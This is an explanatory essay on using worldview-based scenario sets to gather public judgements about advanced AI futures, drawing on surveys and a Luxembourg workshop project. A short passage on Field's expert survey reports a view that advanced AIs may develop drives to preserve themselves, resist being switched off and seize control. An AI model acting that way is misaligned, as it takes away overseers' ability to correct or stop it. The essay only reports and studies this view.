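# Eliciting Public Views on Advanced AI Futures with Worldview-Based Scenario Sets

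## What is a worldview-based scenario set?

A worldview-based scenario set is a small group of stories about the future, each of which follows from a different view of what matters and how the world works. Stakeholders, meaning people or organisations with an interest in the outcome, usually help to write the stories. Readers then judge separately how plausible and how desirable each story is, which helps planners and researchers learn which futures people believe could happen and which they would welcome. The method developed mostly in environmental planning, and researchers have only recently applied it to advanced AI, meaning AI systems, existing or expected, that can do a wide range of skilled human work with little supervision.

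### Scenarios and sets

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre, where it covered the plot of a play and the instructions for scenery and stage hands. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the American research organisation RAND, adopted it for his hypothetical stories about war. By one account, he liked the word because it emphasised inventing a story more than forecasting.

Planners have long complained that nobody agrees on what "scenario" means. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) searched the planning literature back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 instances, kept the 77 that defined the term, and counted the words used. "Future" came up 85 times, "possible" 26 times, "plausible" 19 times and "story" 18 times. Their composite definition is roughly that a scenario is a story or narrative description of a possible and plausible future,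 which outside forces help to shape, and that it belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. The part about sets had the least support, at about a fifth of the key terms. Most of the texts came from one school of scenario planning, so some of the agreement may reflect only that school's usage.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, meant to prompt thought rather than to predict. A scenario set is several scenarios that people read together so that they can learn from the contrasts. Someone who reads a single story about mass unemployment tends to ask whether it will come true. If the same person also reads a story in which the same machines arrive but most people keep their jobs, the natural question becomes why the outcomes differ.

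### Worldviews and value orientations

A worldview is a connected set of beliefs about how the world works and what matters in it. Its value orientation is the part about what is worth pursuing, such as equality, freedom, order or care for nature. Two people can share a value orientation but hold different worldviews. For example, both may value equality, but one thinks markets bring new technology to the poor fairly quickly and the other thinks the technology's owners keep the gains.

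*Conceptualizing sustainable development* (de Vries and Petersen, 2009) describes the sequence that gives the method its name, in work on sustainability, not AI. Analysts first study people's value orientations and their beliefs about the problem, which together make up worldviews, and then translate these worldviews into scenarios with the help of models. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) did this with extensive surveys of the Dutch population and published four scenarios in 2004, mainly about transport, energy and food. It wanted to show that policy choices are unavoidable and to find options that might hold up under several worldviews.

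A scenario can be based on a worldview in two ways. Its writers can suppose that people with that worldview come to run things and follow the consequences, including the bad ones, or they can describe the future those people would like. PBL's *Building scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019) uses "scenario" for both possible and desirable futures. NEXUS FUTURES's *Scenarios*, from a sustainability project that held workshops in Luxembourg, takes the first approach. Each of its scenarios illustrates the influence of different prevailing worldviews and values, and the results should be plausible, challenging and probably uncomfortable in places. This approach seems better for collecting people's judgements afterwards. If each story describes only the future its camp wants, the ratings will show little beyond who belongs to which camp, and won't show whether members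 would still want that future after seeing its costs.

### Plausible, desirable, and the difference

Here are two invented stories about 2040. In *Quiet Handover*, companies and ministries pass one task after another to AI systems because the systems are cheaper. Eventually a few suppliers run most hiring, lending and medical triage, and hardly anyone remembers how to do the work without AI. In *Common Dividend*, the world's governments agree by 2030 to tax AI companies jointly and pay every adult on Earth an equal share of the revenue.

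Plausibility is the judgement that a future could come about by a believable route, and desirability is the judgement of how good or bad it would be if it did. Many readers would find *Quiet Handover* plausible but hate to live in it, while many would like *Common Dividend* but could not explain how such a large treaty could be signed so soon. Desirability judgements can depend on the reader's values. Someone who puts freedom from the state first may regard the dividend as confiscation and the handover as ordinary progress with some flaws, and so prefer the handover.

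Plausibility may also depend on the reader, which is a problem for a method that treats the two judgements as separate. *Behind the Scenarios* (2018), a study of sustainability scenarios, hypothesizes that decision makers find a scenario credible only if they share its underlying worldview. It supports this by comparing the worldviews and policy orientations in one project's scenarios, without a statistical test. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *‘Plausible’ energy scenarios*, proposes a model in which users' impressions depend on the storytelling, their trust in the source, and their own worldviews and habits of thought. If that holds for AI scenarios, a low plausibility rating for *Common Dividend* may partly reflect dislike of the scenario.

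### Possible, plausible, probable

A future is possible if nothing known rules it out, and almost any story about AI meets that test. Hopster, writing about how moral values may change, would exclude possibilities that have no serious chance of becoming actual, because they distract. But "serious chance" already sounds like a probability. Wiek and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, try to avoid relying on probability. They count a scenario as plausible enough if there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable", and they tried this idea out on scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona.

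Probability is much stricter than plausibility. The probabilities of outcomes that cannot happen together must add up to no more than one. They add up to exactly one if the outcomes cover everything that could happen, which a handful of stories never does. A reader can rate three rival scenarios 8 out of 10 for plausibility without contradicting herself, but she cannot give each an 80 per cent probability, because the total would be 240 per cent. Detail also affects the two judgements differently. Each event that a writer adds can only lower the probability of the whole story or leave it unchanged, because P(A and B) ≤ P(A) for any events A and B. If a story has ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the steps before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. Yet a detailed chain of causes may strike a reader as more believable than a bare claim about the end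 point.

Specialists disagree about how strictly to separate plausibility from probability. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, traced the history of both words and tentatively argued that planners should try combining them instead of choosing one. Fildes (2022), in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, is more critical, arguing that scenario builders continue to neglect forecasting and that it remains unclear whether they offer more than plausible stories. He has a point, since events can show that a forecaster's probabilities were badly calibrated, and no comparable check exists for plausibility ratings. However, Derbyshire (2025) observes in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* that surprises can go far beyond what anyone could conceive with the knowledge of the time, so a set that admits only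 plausible stories will miss some of them.

### Three purposes

Much confusion about scenarios goes away once it is clear which question the user wants answered. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) distinguishes three such questions. Each has two variants, which FoAM's *Scenario methods* names.

Predictive scenarios answer the question "What will happen?" They are either forecasts (how many call-centre jobs will AI replace by 2030 if adoption continues as it does now?) or what-if studies (what will happen if chip exports stop?). Explorative scenarios answer "What can happen?", as when a trade union wonders what office work could look like in 2040. External explorative scenarios follow forces the user cannot control, and strategic ones follow the user's own choices. Normative scenarios answer "How can a specific target be reached?" They start from a goal, such as every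 clinic in the world having a reliable diagnostic AI by 2035, and work out how to get there. Preserving scenarios reach the goal by adjusting present arrangements, while transforming ones assume the arrangements themselves have to change.

Kahn would not have accepted the predictive kind as scenarios. Börjeson and colleagues include it because many practitioners use the word that way, but such broad usage leads readers to mistake one kind for another. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, give the example of *The Limits to Growth*, a well-known study of population and resources whose trend data indicated where the world was heading if nothing profound changed. They think much of the later distrust came from a misunderstanding of what such information is for.

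A worldview-based scenario set is explorative. The normative element comes in afterwards, when readers judge how much they would want each future. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2011) describes the NanoFutures project, which followed this order for nanotechnology. Its organisers first developed plausible visions, then sought public preferences among them, and planned to use those preferences to refine the visions.

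### Three ways to build a set

Planners often build scenarios from two drivers of change that are both important and uncertain. They give each driver two possible outcomes and write a story for each of the four combinations. For AI, the drivers might be the speed of progress (fast or slow) and control over the systems (a few firms or many). The stories are easy to understand and remember, and readers can see exactly how any two differ. But this approach gives less attention to other factors and to the reasons for choosing those two drivers.

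Using more drivers reduces the narrowness, but someone then has to choose among many more combinations. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with nine yes-or-no drivers to build the five scenarios in its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. They included whether AI agents speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least twenty countries or regions, among them the US, the EU and China, agree on binding limits. The drivers give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team threw out those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG says it did this because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it thought those futures were unlikely. That may be sensible, but it is a judgement about what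 matters, and a reader of the finished stories would not notice it. CFG acknowledges that judgements of plausibility and relevance vary with perspective.

A scenario set differs from a single detailed forecast, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 looks like" (2021), which CFG cites. That forecast follows one timeline through the growth of computing power, advances in algorithms and the incentives of institutions. This format shows cause and effect more clearly than other formats, and because the events have dates, readers can later check them. But readers can't see at how many points the author could reasonably have gone another way, or how quickly the probability of the whole story shrinks as steps are added. Value disagreements are also hard to see, because the story reflects one author's sense of which developments deserve attention.

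A worldview-based scenario set is a group of stories about the future, each starting from a different view of what matters and how the world works. In a set about AI, one story might start from the views of people who trust invention and markets, another from those of people who put equality and public control first, and a third from those of people who would rather go slowly. Each story also reflects its group's factual beliefs, such as whether governments can keep up. Readers can then see where a disagreement about values leads, and a policymaker can ask which measures would be tolerable in all three futures. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, endorse the view that scenarios are always selective and political, however neutral their makers hope to be. Starting from worldviews at least makes the selection explicit.

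Worldview-based scenario sets also have limitations. Values and factual beliefs change together from one story to the next, so a reader who rejects a story may not know which of the two she objects to. A grid separates its drivers more cleanly. The stories leave out unexpected accidents and wars, because these aren't part of anyone's worldview. And most people hold a mixture of the views that the writers have sorted into separate stories.

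### Stakeholders and the public

Organisers invite stakeholders for their interest in the outcome or their knowledge of it, not at random, so the share of participants who hold a view is a poor estimate of its share among the public. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union to write short scenarios about harm from generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in the news five years ahead. They aimed for 52 people in each group and ended with 119 in all. Equal groups are a good way to collect different fears but would be a poor way to estimate how many Europeans share each one, since technology developers are far less than a third of the population.

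Researchers need a representative sample for that estimate, and PBL surveyed the Dutch population to try to hear from the public in this sense. A project can use both groups, with stakeholders writing the stories and a sample of the public judging them. A summary is misleading if it reports the views of several dozen invited workshop participants as "what the public wants".

### Why advanced AI, and the four steps

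People disagree about what they want from advanced AI as well as about what it will do, and better forecasts would settle only the second disagreement. Forecasting is also difficult, because there is no record of past cases that shows how often societies with such systems fare well or badly. CFG argues that rapid capability gains, AI's part in its own development and political uncertainty limit the use of historical analogies. Avin (2024) surveys the available tools in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* and concludes that none reliably predicts the future of AI. He also worries that utopian and dystopian visions take attention that the many possibilities between them deserve. These problems explain why people use worldview-based sets for AI, but they do not prove that the sets work.

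The work falls into four steps. Organisers first choose the worldviews, and people whose worldview they leave out will have no scenario that reflects it. Writers and stakeholders then build the set, making the stories comparable enough that readers respond to the futures rather than the quality of the writing. Next, researchers collect judgements of plausibility and desirability. They can plot these on a judgement map, a chart that places each scenario by how plausible and desirable one person or group finds it. Finally, someone combines the judgements. Aggregation is any rule that turns many people's judgements, or many maps, into one statement, and even a simple average can mislead. Suppose half the respondents give *Quiet Handover* 10 out of 10 for desirability and the other half give it 0. The average is 5, the same as if everyone were indifferent and gave it 5.

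## Which worldviews should the scenarios represent?

Organisers can take the worldviews for a scenario set from a theory, which fixes the types in advance, or from data, by asking people what they think and grouping those with similar answers. Theory produces clear contrasts, which suit storytelling, but its types may describe few real people. Groups found in data are closer to what people actually think, but they depend on which questions the researchers asked and how many groups they kept.

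### Types from theory

The best-known typology of the first kind is cultural theory. The anthropologist Mary Douglas founded it, and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and the anthropologist Michael Thompson helped develop it. It describes ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how strongly people belong to a close community that shapes their choices, and "grid" is how much fixed roles and rules limit what they may do. A career soldier is high on both, and a freelance trader is low on both.

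The two dimensions give four types. Hierarchists (high group, high grid) trust established institutions, experts and clear ranks. Individualists (low group, low grid) trust competition and personal bargaining. Egalitarians (high group, low grid) want a close community without ranks and distrust big institutions. Fatalists (low group, high grid) live under rules that others make, lack a supportive community, and expect little from trying to change things.

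Thompson also matched each type with a belief about nature. Individualists think nature recovers from almost anything, while egalitarians think a small disturbance could ruin it. Hierarchists think it is stable within limits that experts can find, and fatalists think it is unpredictable. The pairing is useful to scenario writers because it gives each worldview both a social outlook and a belief about how nature works.

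Cultural theorists developed these ideas for risks such as pollution and nuclear power, and the following example only illustrates how the types might respond to advanced AI. Suppose a government plans to let AI systems decide all welfare claims. A hierarchist would fear systems that no responsible authority had approved, and would want official testing and a minister accountable for mistakes. An individualist would fear that the state and one large supplier will shut everyone else out, and would want claimants to be free to use their own AI agents. An egalitarian would fear that the supplier gains while claimants lose their say, and would rather cancel the project than risk irreversible harm. A fatalist would expect the AI to reject her claim just as the office did, and might ask only for a phone number that a person answers.

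De Vries (2019), in *Engaging with the Sustainable Development Goals by going beyond Modernity*, derives a different set of types for sustainability, using one axis from the individual to the collective and another from the material to the immaterial. His four quadrants match the A1, A2, B1 and B2 scenario families that the UN's climate science panel published in 2000. An AI set built on his axes could include a disagreement that grid and group leave out, such as whether people lose something valuable when they confide in a machine, even if its advice is good. Organisers can also devise their own types, as the Luxembourg project did with three ontologies (views of what reality is made of) and the EU Policy Lab, a European Commission unit, did with six archetypal societies.

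### Types from data

Some researchers begin with a theory and then check whether its types turn up in a survey. *A new tool to map the major worldviews* (De Witt, de Boer and colleagues, 2016) does this with the four types in the Integrative Worldview Framework. Roughly, traditional people look to religion and community, modern people to science and material progress, and postmodern people to self-expression and the idea that there are many truths, while integrative people try to reconcile science with spirituality. The team gave a questionnaire based on the framework to representative samples of 527 people in the Netherlands and 556 in the United States.

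The four types appeared "with a reasonable degree of reliability, especially in the Dutch sample", so they were less distinct among Americans, even though the two countries have much in common. Postmodern and integrative respondents worried more about climate change and behaved more sustainably than the others. The team wrote the questions to tell these four types apart, so the result supports the types but doesn't rule out a different set that fits equally well. The result also concerns climate, so it isn't evidence about views on AI.

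Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson proposed in the 1930s, lets researchers start without any types. They collect statements about a topic from interviews, newspapers and online arguments, and choose perhaps 40 that cover the range of views. For AI these might include "A machine should never decide who gets a loan" and "The country that slows down will lose". They then invite a few dozen people who are likely to disagree with one another to sort the statements into columns from "most disagree" to "most agree". Each column has a fixed number of places, so participants can't agree strongly with everything and have to show what matters most to them.

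The researchers then calculate correlations between people, whereas an ordinary survey analysis calculates them between questions. Suppose each person sorts nine statements into columns scored −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which hold one, two, three, two and one statements respectively. If D is the sum of the squared differences between two people's scores for each statement, their correlation is 1 − D/24. Two people who place three statements identically and the other six one column apart have D = 6 and a correlation of 0.75. Two people with exactly opposite sorts have D = 48 and a correlation of −1.

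Factor analysis then reduces these correlations to a few shared patterns, called factors. A person's loading on a factor measures how closely her sort matches it. A common rule treats a loading as significant if it exceeds 2.58/√N, where N is the number of statements, or about 0.41 for 40 statements. The researchers combine the sorts of the people who load clearly on one factor into a model sort, which they interpret with the help of interviews. That model sort could become the starting point for a scenario.

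Q methodology can reveal a viewpoint that the researchers did not expect, if the statements allow participants to express it. But it uses a few dozen participants chosen for their variety, so, like consulting invited stakeholders, it cannot show how common that viewpoint is.

Researchers often identify worldviews by applying latent class analysis to survey responses from a large representative sample. They assume that each respondent belongs to one of several hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. If π_c is the share of people in group c, the probability of a particular set of answers is Σ_c π_c ∏_j P(answer j | c). They then use a computer to find the group sizes and typical answers that make the real responses most likely.

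Stone (2026), in *The UK AI Compass*, used this technique on a survey of 2,911 UK adults from November and December 2025. He grouped people into "mindsets" by their attitudes to AI itself: how worried or excited they are, whom they trust, how fast they think AI is moving and who they think will gain from it.

| Mindset | Share of UK adults | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 58% excited about AI; 41% trust the government to control it |
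| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 42% excited, 46% concerned; 38% trust the government |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 82% have used AI, yet 81% are concerned |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 24% don't know if they are excited or concerned |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 97% concerned; 3% trust the government |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 83% concerned; only 31% have used AI |

Stone settled on six mindsets partly by judgment. He kept the structure of an earlier California study but split one of its groups in two, and he considered both a statistical measure of fit (BIC) and how easily he could interpret the groups. He also reports that the mindsets predict views on AI policy better than any single demographic trait, but this is less impressive than it sounds because he built the mindsets from views about AI.

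The mindsets are also not quite worldviews, because the survey did not include a standard set of questions about values. Stone estimated each group's values from its age, education and politics, then adjusted them using other answers. For example, he counted a move to the Green Party as evidence of concern for nature. He notes that demographic traits usually explain only 5 to 15 per cent of the differences in individuals' values.

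The survey is still a good guide to where AI scenarios should differ. Eighty-five per cent of respondents want stronger laws to make AI safe, and support is high even among Market Optimists. A set of British scenarios that differed only in whether such laws exist would therefore miss the greater disagreement about whether anyone will enforce them. Trust in the government to control AI ranges from 41 per cent in one mindset to 3 per cent in another, so one scenario could have a competent regulator and another could have one captured by industry.

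### Views about AI itself

A person's general worldview doesn't determine what they think AI is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts on how far they agreed with nine statements. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The survey found two clusters of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" view, future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced AIs will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

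Experts' views differed by profession. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 to the claim that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. However, there were only about ten safety researchers, and most of them came through the fellowship programme that funded the study. About 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied, and he acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. The survey is reasonable evidence that the two clusters exist, but it does not show what proportion of experts hold each view.

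The two views are beliefs about how AI will behave, and people with the same values can hold either. An egalitarian who expects AI to remain a tool may call for public ownership, while one who expects it to pursue its own goals may want development to stop. Combining each view with each of cultural theory's four types gives eight stories, which is a lot for one person to read. Organisers could write four, making sure that the cautious characters are not the only ones who believe AI will be uncontrollable. This would make it easier to tell whether a reader rejects a story's values or its factual beliefs.

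Manifestos offer worldviews in which values and beliefs about AI already come together. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three "sociotechnical imaginaries", a term for shared visions of the future that technology is supposed to bring about. They read one text for each:

- For the existential-risk imaginary they use *The Problem* by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity. It puts survival first and wants governments to agree on a way to halt development.
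- For the accelerationist imaginary they use *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, who believes that technology can solve any material problem and that markets spread the benefits. He regards regulation and pessimism as the danger.
- For the critical imaginary they use the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants the communities that technology has harmed to shape it. For DAIR, refusing to build a harmful system is a legitimate choice.

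Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three imaginaries share a kind of determinism, in which the future is more or less settled unless people adopt the imaginary's remedy. Scenario writers who borrow these imaginaries should probably loosen that assumption, since a set of scenarios is supposed to show that things could go several ways. They might write a future in which people halt AI development and later regret the cures they never found, or one in which rapid growth goes well for a decade and then a few firms capture the gains.

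The three texts are a convenient but narrow source. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose the groups in advance, by how each assesses risk, and leave a full classification to later research. Manifesto writers are also unusually committed to their views, and most people don't talk as they do. Stone found that the most common metaphor among British politicians and other elites was AI as a "journey" or "path forward", which made up just 2.3 per cent of the public's descriptions of AI.

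### How well do worldviews predict attitudes to AI?

If people's general values have little to do with their views on AI, stories based on those values may not represent the people they are meant to. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023), in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, provide the most direct test of this connection. In May 2021 they surveyed 3,524 US adults, matching the sample to the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region. They measured individualism and egalitarianism with questions adapted from cultural theory, and also measured general dislike of risk and scepticism about technology.

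The team then fitted a statistical model to the answers, first with all four traits and then with the traits' influence on AI attitudes set to zero. Both versions included demographic factors and the perceived benefits of AI. The table shows the share of variation in the answers that each version explained.

| Attitude | With the four traits | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
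| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| Support for using AI | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| Support for careful management of AI | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| Support for government regulation of AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Adding the traits roughly doubles how much the model explains about perceived benefits, and more than doubles it for management and regulation. The traits seem to add almost nothing to what the model explains about support for using AI, partly because it already includes perceived benefit, through which much of their influence passes. The researchers also warn that the figures for use may be unreliable because of a problem with the model's fit.

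These effects are large enough for scenario writers to take seriously, but too small to reliably infer a person's AI views from her worldview. Even the full model leaves about four-fifths of the variation in support for regulation unexplained, and individualism and egalitarianism account for only part of the improvement. One of the other traits, scepticism about technology, includes agreement that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable", which is already close to an opinion about AI.

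Individualists tended to support the use of AI, as they do with other technologies. Egalitarians did too, which was more surprising because surveys about other technologies had usually found them wary. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have hoped automated decisions would weaken unfair hierarchies. By contrast, the egalitarian in the welfare illustration above expected the supplier to gain at the claimants' expense.

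The survey took place a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, so people's views may have changed. In Stone's British survey, 68 per cent thought AI would mainly benefit the wealthiest households and corporations, and people with the mindsets most anxious about AI were also the keenest to rein in billionaires. The countries and questions differ, so the two surveys can't show whether egalitarians have changed their minds. Writers would do better to ask egalitarians today what they think than to deduce their opinions from a theory.

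Some influences on AI attitudes have little to do with worldviews. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, link Americans' concern about AI to trust in science, whether they favour precaution or unrestricted innovation, and demographics, but also to whether they have used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Someone who tries a chatbot for the first time may become more or less worried about AI without changing her mind about equality or freedom.

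Defenders of worldview-based sets can reply that the stories don't need to predict what any individual thinks, only to lay out the main disagreements so that readers can consider futures they would not have thought of alone. I think that's a good defence of how the stories are written, but it fails if a team later presents the egalitarian story as what egalitarians want. The simplest safeguard is to show each draft to people who hold the worldview and ask whether they recognise their views in it.

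### Mixed people and missing worldviews

Many people do not fit a single type. O’Shaughnessy and colleagues recount that early surveys tried to measure the four types of cultural theory with four separate scales, but many participants did not belong to just one. Later researchers avoided this problem by measuring the two underlying dimensions directly, though critics object that this loses hierarchy and fatalism as distinct outlooks. Experts also mix views. In Field's survey, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent agreed with both.

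De Vries treats his axes as tensions that people live with, not as categories to sort them into. Someone may sincerely want both strict order in hospitals and open competition in software. On this view, the types are positions to write from, and a reader can identify with parts of several stories. Researchers who want to compare readers afterwards can score each one on every dimension instead of assigning a single label.

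The complaint that the typologies are mostly Western is harder to answer. Douglas did her early fieldwork in central Africa, and de Vries draws on Buddhist and Hindu ideas, but the surveys described here covered the general public only in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call for research in non-Western countries. In their review of national policies, Oldenburg and Papyshev say China's government treats AI as an indispensable tool for social stability and economic modernisation, under central planning. None of the three manifestos starts from that outlook, so a set based on them would lack a story in which a capable state directs AI towards national development and citizens judge it by whether their lives improve.

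Translating a Western questionnaire would not fill the gap, because people can only choose among the answers it offers. A Q study could do better if local researchers collected the statements from local conversations. Organisers would still need to hear from people who disagree with their government, because official policy is a poor guide to what the public thinks.

Fatalists are easy to overlook even in the West. People who expect nothing to change rarely write manifestos and have little reason to attend a workshop about the future. None of Oldenburg and Papyshev's three imaginaries represents them, and the scales that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used do not measure fatalism. Yet Stone judged nine of the 48 people in his focus groups to be resigned, believing that effective action on AI would not come, and another 26 to be wavering between resignation and a belief that action was possible.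 He held no group specifically for the Disengaged Traditionalists, the largest mindset and the one least involved with AI. A fatalist story might follow someone whose job, rent and medical appointments come to depend on AI systems that she never chose and cannot question. Organisers would probably have to seek out people like her to write it well.

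## How do stakeholders build the set?

The Luxembourg project on water and land ran from 2017 to 2021 and produced three scenarios for 2045. König and colleagues (2025) describe each stage in *Scenario Design for Regenerative Governance*. They ran the project themselves, and their preprint has not been peer reviewed, so their description of the steps is more reliable than their judgment of how well the steps worked. Although the project was about rivers, farming and planning, a team building a set about AI could follow much the same steps.

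### Interviews, diagrams and short stories

The University of Luxembourg team first set up a reference group of fifteen people from different professions and levels of government, including a ministry official, the co-director of a national authority, municipal staff, farmers and members of three of the country's five river partnerships. The group helped set the objectives, suggested whom to involve and later commented on drafts. Some stakeholders therefore influenced the questions as well as the answers, although the researchers had chosen them.

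Between February 2017 and May 2018, the team interviewed more than 50 people, including regulators, teachers, foresters, consultants and private water users. They asked about uncertainties, contradictions and conflicts over values, and sorted the answers into thirteen themes. For each theme, they placed contrasting quotations side by side, a technique called "chorus of voices". In an AI project, a hospital manager saying that software has halved the waiting list might appear next to a nurse saying that she can no longer explain decisions to patients.

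The first workshop lasted two days in June 2018. Groups of four to six people drew influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how factors that can rise or fall affect one another. The groups had to consider social, ecological, technological and personal factors. A group working on AI might, for example, draw an arrow from "use of AI in hiring" to "trust in employers", because applicants receive rejections that nobody explains. Someone might add that distrustful applicants let AI write hundreds of applications for them, and someone else that employers then need more AI to read them. These links form a loop, which a list of trends would probably miss.

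At the second workshop, in November 2018, participants discussed which of their assumptions might be harmful and how uncertain factors could play out locally, nationally and across the EU. Six groups of four or five people then had two hours to write short stories. For each story, a group picked four or five cards naming uncertain factors, worked out how they were connected and chose a title, such as "Flood prevention for dummies" or "Luxembourg is on fire!". The organisers asked every group for at least three stories, each with a different leader.

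Published counts of these stories differ. NEXUS FUTURES gives 25 on its website, while König and colleagues count eighteen. Eighteen seems more reliable, because it equals three stories from each of six groups and because König and colleagues explain what happened to them: seventeen went into the final scenarios and the team set one aside. (Their table of titles lists only sixteen, so even this count isn't perfectly tidy.)

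The project's website gives 63 participants for the three workshops, while the paper gives 40 to 50 for each workshop and over 100 for the whole project. These figures are consistent if 63 is the number of different people who attended the workshops. Three workshops of 40 to 50 people make 120 to 150 attendances, or about two per person. Interviewees who did not attend a workshop could easily bring the project total above 100.

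### Merging the stories into three scenarios

To merge the seventeen stories, the researchers compared the diagrams, written templates and recorded presentations, then sorted the stories into three clusters. They matched each cluster with an ontology, a view of what is real, from *Metaphors We Live By*, a 1980 book by the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson.

Objectivists believe things have properties that don't depend on who experiences them, so science can describe the world correctly. Subjectivists believe meaning is always meaning to a person, and depends on feelings, values and intuition as well as reason. Experientialists believe truth depends on concepts that people form and test by dealing with one another and their surroundings. If asked whether an AI system that allocates housing is fair, an objectivist might look up its error rate, a subjectivist might ask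 the applicants how it treated them, and an experientialist might want to live with it for a year and see how it affects the neighbourhood.

| Scenario | View of what is real | What counts as progress | Role of AI and digital technology | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Sustainability | Objectivist | Growth and efficient technology | AI takes over many political and everyday decisions | Inequality, dullness, weakened democracy |
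| Common Good and Knowledge | Subjectivist | Human dignity, well-being and local participation | Strong data protection, but widespread cybercrime | Regional rivalry, failing national infrastructure |
| Web of Life | Experientialist | Recovery of ecosystems | AI informs people's decisions but doesn't replace them | Less personal freedom and weaker property rights |

People in the three futures also see nature differently, as resilient in the first, unpredictable in the second and vulnerable in the third. These beliefs resemble those of the types in cultural theory.

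Participants could challenge the drafts at a third workshop in January 2019. The team then commissioned five expert contributions, on climate, water supply, land use, the circular economy and the law and history of water governance, which three writing teams used to fill in the stories. The experts' work made the scenarios easier to compare. For example, Luxembourg has 1.2 million inhabitants in *Smart Sustainability*, each using about 145 litres of water a day, and 930,000 in *Common Good and Knowledge*, each using about 170 litres. Awkward details also make the stories worth judging. In this case, people who care more about their rivers use more water per head than people who leave the matter to technology.

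The details also make the stories less one-sided. In *Web of Life*, taxes on goods and services provided mostly by AI and robots fund an optional basic income, but anyone who takes it must spend at least 20 hours a week on work such as composting, shepherding or growing vegetables. A reader might like the basic income but dislike the work requirement.

It is harder to tell how far the three ontologies came from the participants. König and colleagues looked for them in the metaphors people used, associating machines and armies with objectivism, ideals and health with subjectivism, and rooting and budding with experientialism. They found that people from different professions fitted the three types fairly well. But the team already had Lakoff and Johnson's types in mind, and another team might have found two types or five in the same transcripts. König and colleagues accept that the types are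 a gross simplification and that the group was culturally rather uniform, with no non-Western viewpoints.

The set isn't neutral either. König and colleagues want scenarios to encourage the regeneration of nature, an aim they base on an ethics of human responsibility towards all living species. In their comparison, water and soil quality is worst by far in *Smart Sustainability* and best in *Web of Life*. That may well be what would happen, but an engineer who holds the worldview behind *Smart Sustainability* could fairly ask whether its defenders had a chance to argue for a better outcome. The same problem would arise if people who worry about AI wrote the scenario in which AI enthusiasts get their way.

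In the story that the team set aside, an accident at Cattenom, a French nuclear power station near the border, kills much of the population, and the survivors found a new Luxembourg in Iceland. Participants disagreed about its significance. An accident can happen under any worldview, so the story doesn't belong to any one of the three scenarios. Organisers of an AI set will probably receive similar stories, such as one about a cyberattack or a war over chip factories. They could keep such a story as a shock and ask how the society in each scenario would cope with it.

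### Using the finished set

The team described two occasions on which groups used the set. On 9 December 2020, fifteen people from ministries, public administrations and municipalities met online to discuss plans for adapting to climate change. They split into groups, each using one scenario as its frame of reference. According to König and colleagues, some participants went further than people usually do in such meetings, for example by discussing larger investments in river restoration, urban gardening and municipal solar power. But every group concentrated on easy measures, and none had time to discuss the beliefs behind the scenarios. Only four people completed the evaluation questionnaire, and no comparison group discussed the same plans without scenarios.

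The second occasion was a four-hour workshop about a greenbelt around Luxembourg City. Twenty-seven planners, scientists, officials, consultants and people from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) took part. They had received a video about the scenarios ten days earlier, but only about 40 per cent said they had watched most of it. Their list of forces that might change the city included war, social instability and AI, and two participants cited the scenarios as a reason for raising such distant concerns.

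They then split into three groups to propose projects. In two, experts in computer modelling took charge. These groups considered several specific projects, dismissed them as too contested, and asked for money to build models that would show where to invest. In the closing discussion, people from NGOs and researchers who study the links between society and ecology objected that experts would make the decisions without local people.

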